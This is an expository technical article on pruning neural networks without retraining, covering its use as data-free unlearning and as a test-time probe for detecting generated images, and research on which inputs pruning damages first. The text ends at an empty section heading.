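# Pruning a Neural Network to Make It Forget Without Training Data, and Its Use as a Test-Time Probe

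## Weights, features, pruning and forgetting

Pruning is the removal of weights from a trained neural network, usually by setting them to zero. Engineers use it mostly to make networks smaller and reduce the computation they need. It also damages what the network has learned, and performance degrades on some inputs well before others. Researchers have found two uses for this damage. One is machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained network behave as if it had never seen certain data. Pruning is a crude way to do this, but it needs no training data. The other use is to learn about an input by comparing the network's output for it before and after pruning. *Generated Images Are Easier to Forget* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to detect AI-generated images.

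### Networks and their features

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. For an image, the input list holds the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The calculation runs through a series of layers. The simplest kind, the fully connected layer, computes

$$y = Wx + b$$

where $x$ is the list coming in, $y$ is the list going out, $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a list of offsets. Every number in $y$ is a weighted sum of all the numbers in $x$, plus its offset. One row of $W$ together with its offset makes up one neuron. Between layers sits a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, give the reason: without it, a stack of such layers would collapse into a single linear transformation, and depth would buy nothing.

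To set the weights, the training algorithm takes a small batch of examples, uses a loss function to measure how far the network's outputs are from the targets, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Unlearning is difficult mostly because every batch shifts many weights, and the final values don't show which examples moved them.

For pruning, a feature is the whole vector of numbers a network uses to represent an input, either partway through its calculation or at the end. Good features place similar inputs close together, so people can reuse them for tasks the network never trained on. A network used this way is called a backbone. The most important backbones for the detector are DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

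### Inside a transformer block

DINOv2 and several versions of CLIP are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In the ViT-Large size, each vector has 1,024 entries. The network adds one more vector, the class token, whose final state serves as the feature of the whole image. All the vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 24 in ViT-Large, which have the same structure but different weights.

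A block has two halves. Attention comes first. It multiplies every patch's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The match between one patch's query and another patch's key determines how much of the other patch's value goes into the update:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns the raw matches into shares that sum to one. The other half consists of two fully connected layers, fc1 and fc2. In ViT-Large, fc1 widens the vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, a non-linear function acts on the result, and fc2 brings it back to 1,024. Only attention moves information between patches, while the fully connected layers work on each patch alone (Murphy, 2026, *From independent patches to coordinated attention*).

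Neither half replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, a block does this to the vectors $z$:

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(z), \qquad z'' = z' + \text{fc2}(\text{fc1}(z'))$$

with the non-linear function between fc1 and fc2. What leaves the last block is therefore a running sum of the starting vector and everything the blocks have added along the way. Zeroing weights in one block's fc2 changes what that block adds and leaves the earlier contributions in place, although every later block then has to work from an altered sum.

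### Pruning and sparsity

Magnitude pruning sets every weight whose absolute value falls below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In practice, people usually choose the share of weights to remove, and that share determines the threshold. For example, if a neuron has the weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.6 and 0.02, pruning half of them leaves 0.8, 0, 0.6 and 0. If all four inputs equal 1, the neuron's sum changes only from 1.37 to 1.40. The method assumes that small weights have a negligible impact on the prediction, as *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) states. Whether this holds also depends on the inputs, because a small weight multiplied by a large input can still contribute a good deal.

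Sparsity is the share of weights that equal zero after pruning. The term is less ambiguous than "compression ratio", which different papers define in opposite ways, according to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023). A network that keeps a tenth of its weights has a ratio of 10 in one paper and 10% in another. A sparsity figure is still hard to interpret unless the reader knows which weights it covers. The fc2 layer of a single ViT-Large block holds about 4.2 million of the network's roughly 307 million weights, so pruning that layer to 90% sparsity removes only slightly more than 1% of the network's weights.

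Unstructured pruning removes individual weights wherever they lie. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as a neuron with all its incoming and outgoing weights, a channel, an attention head, or an entire block. (In a transformer, removing a block means that the running sum passes through unchanged at that point.) Unstructured pruning tends to preserve accuracy better, but *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it needs extreme sparsity and specialised data structures before it makes a network any faster, whereas structured pruning shrinks the tables of weights themselves. When the purpose of pruning is to observe its effect on features, speed hardly matters, and unstructured pruning gives finer control over how much is removed.

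Pruning was first used to compress networks. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) describes an influential method that removes every connection with a weight below a threshold, then retrains the remaining connections. It was meant to fit large networks onto mobile devices while keeping their original accuracy.

Retraining repairs the damage from pruning, and it requires data. People who want that damage, for unlearning or measurement, skip retraining.

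### What forgetting can mean

Papers use the word "forgetting" for several things that need not occur together. In the loosest sense, a network forgets when it handles some inputs worse than it did before. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) uses roughly this sense, defining forgetting as the degradation of previously acquired knowledge, whereas *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (2024) reserves the word for the intentional removal of data or its influence. The broader sense fits pruning better, because zeroing weights measurably harms performance whether or not anyone meant to remove particular data.

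Loss of stored information is a stronger condition. Suppose someone deletes the "cat" output neuron from an animal classifier. The network can no longer give that answer, so its accuracy on cats is zero. But its features for cat photographs are unchanged, and anyone could train a new output neuron on them. In a related result, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) proved in *Erased, but Not Gone* that a network can match, on every training example, the outputs of a network that never saw the deleted data and still represent those examples differently inside.

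Researchers have two common ways to check whether a network still holds information that its output doesn't show. They can train a linear classifier on the features and see whether it succeeds where the network fails, as *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) does. Or they can retrain the network briefly and see how fast the ability returns. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) calls forgetting reversible if such retraining almost restores the original performance, and irreversible if a significant drop remains. If the retraining examples come from the forgotten data, part of the recovery may be new learning, so the fair comparison is with a network that never had the knowledge.

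Unlearning in the strict sense is defined in terms of training data. It splits the training set $D$ into a forget set $F$, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set $R$, whose influence should stay. Training a new network from scratch on $R$ alone is called exact unlearning, and *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the retrained network as the field's "de facto gold standard". Retraining a large network for every deletion request takes far too much compute, so most research goes into approximate methods, which edit the existing network to try to bring it close to the one retraining would have produced.

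"Close" has a formal definition. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so retraining produces a slightly different network each time, and the comparison has to be between two probability distributions over networks. In the version that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out, an unlearning method must satisfy, for every set $S$ of possible networks,

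$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two networks exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

By this standard, a network that has unlearned an image perfectly may still classify it correctly. A network retrained without one ordinary photograph of a cat will very probably still recognise that cat, because it learned about cats from the thousands of other cat photographs in the training set. Triantafillou and colleagues say that only the additional knowledge from training on the forget set has to be removed. They propose calling this "untraining", and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour of which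 the forget set is only a sample. In both cases, a lower score on the forget set is not necessarily better. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, likewise argue that a score should be judged by its distance from the retrained network's score, in either direction.

Erasing everything a network has learned is easy, but unlearning is hard because the network must still perform well on the retain set. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) considers adding random noise to the weights. More noise makes the network depend less on any of its training data, but may also worsen its performance. Pruning to 100% sparsity would likewise erase everything. The useful levels of noise or sparsity are in between, where the network has lost some knowledge and the rest still works.

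Magnitude pruning removes weights according to their size, without using a forget set, and impairs whatever depends on the small ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues that changing a model's behaviour is not equivalent to removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set. By that criterion, pruning alone is forgetting in the broad sense. Nie and colleagues nevertheless call their pruning step "data-free unlearning". "Data-free" is accurate, since the computation uses only the weights and no examples. A data-driven method computes the change from examples, either by scoring how much each weight matters for them or by training the network further. Optimal brain damage, an early pruning method, is data-driven because it estimates how much the loss would rise if a given weight were removed, and computing a loss requires examples. "Data-free"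 describes only how the change to the network is computed, and a person may still have looked at examples when choosing which layer to prune and how heavily.

### The probe and its score

The probe itself is short to state. Keep the original network, with weights $\theta$, and make a pruned copy of it, with weights $\theta'$. When an input $x$ arrives, feed it to both, take the feature $F$ that each produces, and compute the cosine similarity of the two:

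$$s(x) = \cos\big(F(x;\theta), F(x;\theta')\big) = \frac{F(x;\theta)\cdot F(x;\theta')}{\|F(x;\theta)\|\,\|F(x;\theta')\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so a feature that pruning only stretched or shrank would count as unchanged. A low $s(x)$ means that pruning greatly changed the direction of the feature for input $x$. This measurement is a test-time probe because it is made on a finished network when an input comes in.

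The detector is meant to score natural images, meaning photographs of the world, higher than generated ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive (here a natural image) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative (a generated one). Suppose three natural images score 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, and three generated images score 0.93, 0.88 and 0.80. The natural image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.90 against 0.93, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

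AUROC measures only how the scores rank the images, so it can be computed without choosing a cut-off. Labelling an image requires a cut-off, and accuracy depends on which one is chosen. With the six scores above, labelling every image that scores over 0.94 as natural gets five right, while a cut-off of 0.85 gets only four right, even though the AUROC is the same.

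## How removing weights changes a network's features

Pruning changes a network's weights in the same way for every input, but it can leave one input's features almost intact and severely distort another's. This is because different inputs' features depend on different weights, which a method that removes weights by size does not take into account.

### The first-order account

Treat the original weights $\theta$ and the pruned weights $\theta'$ each as one long vector. The difference $\Delta\theta = \theta - \theta'$ contains every removed weight at its old value and zeros everywhere else. Now hold the input $x$ fixed and treat its feature $f(x;\theta)$ as a function of the weights alone. For a small change in the weights,

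$$f(x;\theta') - f(x;\theta) \approx -J(x)\,\Delta\theta$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of derivatives with one row for each number in the feature and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that number changes as that weight changes. If a weight's column is close to zero for an input, removing the weight barely changes that input's feature. The table differs between inputs, so removing the same weight may change another input's feature substantially.

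Magnitude pruning makes the length $\|\Delta\theta\|$ as small as it can be for a given number of removed weights. The squared length is the sum of the squares of the removed weights. If a cut takes out a larger weight and leaves a smaller one in place, swapping the two lowers the sum, so the minimum comes from removing the smallest weights. But this only limits the damage from one side:

$$\|J(x)\,\Delta\theta\| \le \|J(x)\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|$$

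where $\|J(x)\|$ is the most that $J(x)$ can stretch any vector. Magnitude pruning minimises the second factor and has no control over the first, which changes from input to input.

A layer with three inputs and two outputs is enough to show the effect. Pruning every entry below 0.3 in absolute value gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 1 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

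The length of $\Delta\theta$ is about 0.32 whatever the input. Two inputs fare very differently:

| Input | Original feature | Feature after pruning | Length of the shift | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (1.05, 0.60) | (1.00, 0.50) | 0.11 | 0.998 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 2) | (0.72, −0.17) | (0.30, 0.20) | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The largest component of the second input, the 2, reached the output only through the weights 0.2 and −0.2. Multiplied by 2, these small weights contributed 0.4 and −0.4, more than anything else did. Keeping only these two weights and removing the other four would preserve this input's feature better. The feature would become (0.4, −0.4), with a cosine similarity of 0.85, even though $\|\Delta\theta\|$ would be four and a half times as large. The same cut would reduce the first input's feature to (0, 0).

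The step from a shift to a cosine similarity has a simple approximation too. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, derive it for a feature $h$ that pruning shifts by $\Delta h$:

$$1 - \cos(h, h+\Delta h) \approx \frac{\|\Delta h_\perp\|^2}{2\|h\|^2}$$

where $\Delta h_\perp$ is the part of the shift at right angles to $h$. The sideways part of the shift counts, and it counts relative to the length of the feature. For the first input above, the formula gives a loss of similarity of 0.0013, and the true figure is 0.0015. For the second it predicts a similarity of 0.94 when the true value is 0.68. The formula assumes a small shift, and here pruning also cut the feature's extent along its original direction to a third, so the same sideways movement turned it much further.

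The first-order account has the same limit, since it omits terms that grow with the square of $\|\Delta\theta\|$. The cuts people make in practice are often large. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve around zero, the smallest half of them hold only about 7% of the layer's sum of squares, and removing them gives a $\|\Delta\theta\|$ of about 27% of the layer's own length. The smallest 90% hold about 56%, which puts $\|\Delta\theta\|$ at 75%. This is hardly a small perturbation. What rescues the account to some extent is that a fully connected layer's output is linear in its own weights. If the cut affects a single fc2 layer, as in the detector that Nie and colleagues built, the formula gives the shift in that layer's output exactly, and errors enter only as the shift passes through later blocks. (To explain why the detector works, they assume that $J(x)\Delta\theta$ tends to be larger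 for generated images than for natural ones.)

### What pruning does to the training loss

Compression research has mostly cared about the loss, and here the mathematics goes one order further. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, expand the change in the loss $E$ when each weight $u_i$ changes by $\delta u_i$:

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots$$

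The $g_i$ are the slopes of the loss, which make up its gradient. The $h_{ij}$ are the second derivatives of the loss, which make up a table called the Hessian. An entry $h_{ii}$ measures how sharply the loss curves when only weight $i$ changes, and the other entries measure how the effect of changing one weight depends on changes to another.

Even for their network of about 2,600 weights, the Hessian had 6.5 million entries, so they simplified. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the slopes are zero, and they dropped the interactions between weights and everything beyond the second order. Deleting weight $k$ means changing it by $-u_k$, and the predicted rise in the loss, which they call the weight's saliency, is then

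$$s_k = \frac{h_{kk}\,u_k^2}{2}$$

Ranking by magnitude gives the same order as ranking by saliency if the curvature $h_{kk}$ is the same for every weight. Otherwise, a small weight in a sharply curved direction can matter more than a large one in a flat direction.

On a network that read handwritten digits, deleting weights by saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them by magnitude. Random deletion raised it too much to fit on the same chart. The predicted loss agreed well with the real loss for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that, the real loss was higher than predicted, partly because interactions between weights, which the prediction ignored, had become important. *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning* (1993) introduced a successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, which includes these interactions. On a small network trained to compute "exclusive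 or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), it deleted the correct weights every time, which neither magnitude pruning nor the earlier saliency method did. According to the paper, magnitude pruning often removes the wrong weights because small ones can be necessary for a low error.

At a minimum of the loss, the slope of the loss is zero only on average over the training set. A given change in the weights would lower the loss on some examples and raise it on others, and these effects cancel. Because $J(x)$ is defined for a single input, it involves no such cancellation. Pruning can therefore change the features of particular inputs substantially while leaving the average loss nearly unchanged, and a probe depends on this kind of damage.

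### Adding the size of the activations

The worked example suggests an obvious repair, which is to multiply each weight by the size of the number it acts on. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, do this in a method called Wanda. It scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|$$

where $X_j$ lists the values that input $j$ takes over a set of calibration examples. The square of this score is what Optimal Brain Damage would give, up to a constant factor, if the "loss" were the squared change in the output of one neuron: deleting the weight changes the output by $W_{ij}X_j$, and the squares add up to $W_{ij}^2\|X_j\|^2$.

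The correction matters a great deal in language models. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B by magnitude raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 17.29, while removing half with Wanda raised it to 7.26. In OPT-13B, removing only 20% of the weights by magnitude raised perplexity from about 10 to about 9,000, while Wanda left it unchanged. Sun and colleagues point to a few entries in the hidden features of large language models that are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight on one of these entries can contribute a lot to the output, like the 0.2 in the worked example. *Wanda++* (2025) likewise says that magnitude pruning assumes a layer's inputs have similar sizes, and notes that later work improved the Wanda score by restoring the gradient term that Optimal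 Brain Damage had dropped.

Wanda needs a little data. Sun and colleagues used 128 text sequences, and a single sequence still gave a perplexity of 7.66. They also found that they could partly repair magnitude pruning without any data by ranking each weight only against others that read the same input, since $\|X_j\|$ is then the same for all of them and doesn't affect the ranking. This lowered the perplexity from 17.29 to 8.86, so most of the damage from magnitude pruning in this model came from comparing weights whose inputs differ in size. Wanda also beat magnitude pruning on two image classifiers, including the vision transformer DeiT-B, most clearly at 70% and 80% sparsity.

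The calibration examples also affect how well pruning preserves each input's features. In the worked example, Wanda calibrated only on (0.3, 0.2, 2) would keep the weights 0.2 and −0.2 and destroy the other input's feature. If it were calibrated on both inputs, it would make the same cut as magnitude pruning. Magnitude pruning uses no calibration examples, but it still better preserves the features of inputs that training routed through large weights.

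*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best direct evidence that which weights are removed matters more than how large they are. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched the vision transformer DeiT-III for a "circuit", a small set of internal values that reproduces the network's decision about the class when every other value is fixed at its average. Zhang then pruned the network to 70% sparsity, without retraining, and put back only the removed weights that lay inside one class's circuit. Summed over all classes, this undid 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning and 93% of the damage from Wanda, where damage is the drop in the log-probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators had fallen from 92% to 48%, and restoring the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%.

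In the most informative control, Zhang restored weights from outside the circuit, matching the number of circuit weights in every layer and every range of pruning scores. With Wanda, restoring these weights undid 8% of the damage, while restoring the circuit's weights undid 94%. The two sets were equally important by Wanda's scores, so their different effects must come from which weights each class used. However, DeiT-III learned from labelled images, and Zhang did not test self-supervised networks such as DINOv2.

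### Weights, neurons, heads and blocks

Different kinds of pruning disturb a transformer's running sum in different ways. In ViT-Large, the output of fc2 is a sum of 4,096 vectors, one for each neuron of fc1, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. Unstructured pruning zeroes some entries in these vectors. Every neuron can still contribute, but in a slightly wrong direction, and the errors spread over the whole feature.

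Removing a neuron deletes its vector, so the running sum loses a contribution in one fixed direction. The size of that contribution depends on the input, and it is zero for an image that doesn't activate the neuron. An attention head is a larger unit. Each block of ViT-Large has 16 heads, which run attention in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Without one of them, the sum loses the information that head would have brought in from other patches. Removing whole neurons, heads or blocks gives a $\|\Delta\theta\|$ at least as large as magnitude pruning does when both remove the same number of weights from the same set, because a whole unit contains large weights as well as small ones.

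Even so, removing a whole layer may change the running sum surprisingly little. He and colleagues removed one layer at a time from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B and compared the sum with and without that layer. The cosine similarity between the two stayed high for nearly every layer, with exceptions at the first and last. Removing individual weights inside a layer gave a similar pattern. The similarity stays high because their formula divides the shift by the length of the entire sum, and one layer usually adds only a small part of that sum. The sum is still short early in the network, which may be why the first layer is an exception.

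The small shifts add up. He et al. removed eight attention layers from Mistral-7B and, in a separate test, eight of its fully connected (MLP) layers. Without the attention layers, the average score on multiple-choice tests rose from 69.3 to 69.8, but the average on tasks where the model has to write out an answer fell from 22.3 to 13.2. Without the MLP layers, the two averages fell to 64.3 and 0.8. The comparison between the two kinds of layer isn't quite fair, because the eight MLP layers held about 1.4 billion weights and the attention layers only about 0.3 billion. This imbalance matters less when comparing the two kinds of task, because each pruned model was tested on both.

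A pruned network's features can look almost unchanged when its output has changed completely. This is partly because of softmax, which a language model applies to its raw scores for the possible next words to get their probabilities. Suppose that two words have raw scores of 20 and 19, and pruning changes them to 19 and 20. The cosine similarity of the scores is 0.999. But the probabilities go from 73% and 27% to 27% and 73%, and their similarity is only 0.65, because softmax responds to the differences between scores even when they are small relative to the scores. When the model writes text, each changed word also becomes part of its next input, so the outputs of the original and pruned models drift further apart. A measurement of pruning damage therefore depends on where in the network someone takes it.

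A cut also changes on its way through the network. If pruning shifts the running sum by $\delta$ just after block $k$, the next block passes $\delta$ on and adds its own reaction to it. To first order, the shift at the end of a network with $L$ blocks is

$$(I + B_L)\cdots(I + B_{k+2})(I + B_{k+1})\,\delta$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged and $B_l$ is the Jacobian of what block $l$ adds. If the later blocks react weakly, $\delta$ arrives more or less as it started. They can also amplify it or partly cancel it, and an early cut gives them more chances to do either. A cut in the last block gets no such treatment and lands directly on the feature. Nie and colleagues' detector does much worse when they prune the top block.

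Before each half of a block, layer normalisation rescales the running sum to a standard size. If pruning has shortened the sum by removing part of it, the rescaling enlarges what is left, including contributions that pruning never touched. A block can therefore receive a distorted version of information that is still intact in the sum. Zhang had to limit this effect when searching for circuits, because it let a few remaining values make up for the ones removed.

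### How far pruned networks drift from their parents

Shifts in single layers don't show whether a pruned network still computes roughly the same function as the original. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, measured this in convolutional networks, an older design that slides small sets of weights, called filters, across an image. For comparison, they used a second network of the same design, trained separately from a different random start.

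To find the pixels on which a network relies, researchers took 2,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and removed the least informative pixels one by one until only 10% remained. The pixels that were enough for the original network to classify the images confidently were also enough for its pruned copies, but not for a separately trained network. This held over a range of sparsities but failed at 98%. Copies with individual weights removed were generally more confident on these pixels than copies with whole filters removed. In another test, the researchers added random noise to images and counted how often two networks gave the same label. The pruned copies agreed with the original more often than the separately trained network did, and agreement fell with more pruning.

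So pruned networks keep much of the parent's way of classifying images, but pruning tends to harm accuracy sooner on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. Liebenwein and colleagues defined a network's "prune potential" as the largest share of weights they could remove while keeping the error within half a percentage point of the original. For ResNet20, a small network, it was 85% on ordinary test images and 67% on average for images with corruptions such as noise or altered brightness. For VGG16 it fell from 98% to 81%. For WRN16-8, a wide network, it fell only from 98% to 96%, so the drop depends heavily on the network's design.

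These networks had gone through several rounds of pruning and retraining, so the results are a poor guide to a probe that skips retraining. Distances right after pruning would probably be larger. Zhang also retrained an unpruned copy of DeiT-III as a control, and on most measures of its neurons, sparse features and explanations, retraining changed the network at least as much as pruning to 70% sparsity did. Zhang's pruned networks, too, tolerated less disruption after retraining. When Zhang fixed a random tenth of the internal values at their averages, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the networks at 70% sparsity kept 50 to 55%, and those at 90% kept almost none.

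Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, studied pruned transformers without retraining them. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break a feature vector into a few active directions out of thousands. (They call each direction a "feature".) They trained autoencoders on three small language models before and after pruning and counted how many directions had a close match in both. In Gemma 2 2B at 30% sparsity, 79% had a match after Wanda pruning, but only 21% did after magnitude pruning. Rarely active directions were more likely to have a match than common ones. In Gemma 3 1B, after magnitude pruning to 30% sparsity, 76% of the rarest fifth had a match, compared with 15% of the most common fifth.

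The result for rare directions may be partly an artefact of how the autoencoders were initialised. Two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model from different random starts share only 2 to 4% of their directions, and the comparisons across pruning use one fixed start as the reference. If both autoencoders begin from the same random numbers, a direction that is seldom active may match only because training has hardly changed it. A more reliable test applies one existing autoencoder to both the unpruned and pruned models. For Gemma 3, the share of variation it failed to reconstruct rose from 1.1% to 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights, and to 7.7% after magnitude pruning.

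Pruning that preserved more of a model's directions did not always leave a better model. In Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved 67% of the directions and magnitude pruning preserved 52%, but perplexity was worse with Wanda, at 822 against 333. When Borobia and colleagues switched off single directions, those that had survived pruning affected the output about as much as those that had not, with a difference of at most 1.2% between the two groups.

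## Which examples and knowledge are lost first

Average accuracy is a poor guide to what pruning has damaged, because the same drop can come from a small loss on every kind of input or a large loss on a few. Hooker, Courville and colleagues started this line of research with *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They trained image classifiers on three datasets, the largest of which was ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. At each sparsity level they tested, from 30% to 90%, they trained 30 networks from different random starts and compared them with unpruned networks trained the same way. They needed many networks because even two unpruned networks classify many images differently.

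### The images that change

Hooker and colleagues compared the populations by vote. An image is a "pruning identified exemplar", or PIE, if the label that the pruned networks give most often differs from the label that the unpruned networks give most often. They also tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy. These are the results for ImageNet:

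| | Unpruned | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.68% | 76.46% | 75.87% | 75.02% | 72.60% |
| Classes significantly changed | – | 68 | 170 | 372 | 637 |
| PIEs | – | 1,819 | 2,193 | 3,073 | 5,136 |

At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy is only four points lower, but accuracy has changed significantly for 637 classes, and 10.27% of the test images are PIEs. The classes whose accuracy fell lost more, on average, than the others gained.

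The figures for 30% sparsity barely exceed what ordinary variation would produce. The test used a 5% threshold, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass it by chance. The experiment also included networks whose weights were stored with 16 bits instead of 32, which left accuracy at 76.65%. These networks had 58 changed classes and 2,019 PIEs, which is more PIEs than at 30% sparsity. The results at 70% and 90% sparsity are far above this level.

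PIEs are hard even for an unpruned network. On a sample of the PIEs found at 90% sparsity, an unpruned network's accuracy was 39.81%, compared with 76.75% on the whole test set. On the PIEs found at 30% sparsity, it was 26%. On CelebA, where the task was to say whether a celebrity is blond, an unpruned network's accuracy on PIEs was 50%, no better than chance.

To find out what makes these images hard, Hooker and colleagues showed 85 volunteers 1,230 ImageNet images, a balanced mix of PIEs and others, without saying which were which. The volunteers found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the PIEs and 9% of the others. They saw more than one object in 59% of the PIEs and 40% of the others. Labeling 44% of the PIEs and 9% of the others required telling apart closely related classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab. Visible corruption, such as blur, was about equally common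 in both groups.

Rarity only partly explains which examples pruning affects. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning harms the long tail of less frequent examples, and they report that PIEs over-represent uncommon attributes. But many ImageNet PIEs have no single correct label. A photograph of a paddle lying in a canoe isn't especially unusual, and a network that switches from one label to the other hasn't obviously forgotten anything.

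The voting rule also favours borderline images, because a tiny shift in the features is enough to flip the label near a decision boundary. Suppose 16 unpruned networks label an image a paddle and 14 label it a canoe. If pruning reverses the count, the image is a PIE, even though as few as two networks may have changed their label. Now suppose all 30 label another image a crab, and only 16 still do after pruning. That image is not a PIE, even though 14 networks changed their label. A probe that compares features measures the shift directly, so it may not identify the same images.

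The results on corrupted images are better evidence that pruning reduces accuracy more on unusual inputs, because their labels are as reliable as those of the clean versions. The networks had trained only on ordinary photographs. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell from 69.5% to 64.1% on images with altered brightness, a relative loss of 8%, compared with 5% on clean images. With impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, it fell from 42.2% to 25.3%, a relative loss of 40%. (The main text attributes this drop to shot noise, but the full results list it under impulse noise.) Difficulty alone can't explain the gap, because unpruned networks were about as accurate on images with altered contrast (42.3%) as on those with impulse noise, yet pruning caused a relative loss of only 10% on the altered-contrast images.

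Finding PIEs doesn't require the true labels, so Hooker and colleagues call it an unsupervised protocol that can be performed at test time. This is close to a test-time probe, except that it takes dozens of networks and detects only changes in the predicted label. Other researchers have since used pruned copies to look for rare inputs.

However, magnitude pruning removed weights from these networks gradually during training, and the removed weights kept receiving updates, so each network could adapt to the pruning. Like Liebenwein and colleagues' retrained networks, they are a poor guide to pruning a finished network once without retraining, which may reduce accuracy on different images.

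### Why some groups lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer an explanation in terms of the loss. For a group $a$ of examples, let $R(a)$ be the rise in that group's average loss when pruning changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$. They prove that

$$R(a) \le \|g_a\|\,\|\Delta\theta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(H_a)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2 + O(\|\Delta\theta\|^3)$$

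where $g_a$ is the gradient of the loss on the group's own examples, and $\lambda(H_a)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the group's Hessian, meaning the curvature in its most sharply curved direction. This is the expansion behind Optimal Brain Damage, applied to one group at a time. Since $\Delta\theta$ is the same for everyone, the groups' bounds differ only through their gradients and curvatures.

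At a minimum the gradient is zero on average, but not necessarily for each group. With two groups of $n_a$ and $n_b$ examples, training stops where

$$n_a g_a + n_b g_b = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\|g_b\|}{\|g_a\|} = \frac{n_a}{n_b}$$

If the majority has 900 examples and the minority 100, the minority's gradient is nine times as large as the majority's. The network is still far from the best weights for the minority, and a further change in the weights can increase the loss more for the minority than for the majority.

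Curvature depends on how close the examples are to the decision boundary. For a two-class classifier that gives one class the probability $p$, the bound on the curvature contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. A second term grows with the group's errors. Both terms fit what Hooker and colleagues found, because PIEs are images that unpruned networks often misclassify and are presumably often undecided about.

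Tran and colleagues tested this on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with a network that classified ethnicity. White faces made up 42% of the data and the group labelled "Others" 7%. As they removed more of the smallest weights, accuracy on White faces held steady, then rose at high sparsity, while accuracy on "Others" fell sharply. The smaller groups also had larger gradients, as predicted.

Still, an upper bound shows only that a group could lose more, not that it will. The bound uses the gradient's length but ignores its direction, so a group with a large gradient may even improve if pruning happens to move the weights in a direction that lowers its loss. In another of their tests, with a small network and faces grouped by age, the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed from 17.9 to 13.4 points as pruning increased from 30% to 90%.

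### Memorised exceptions

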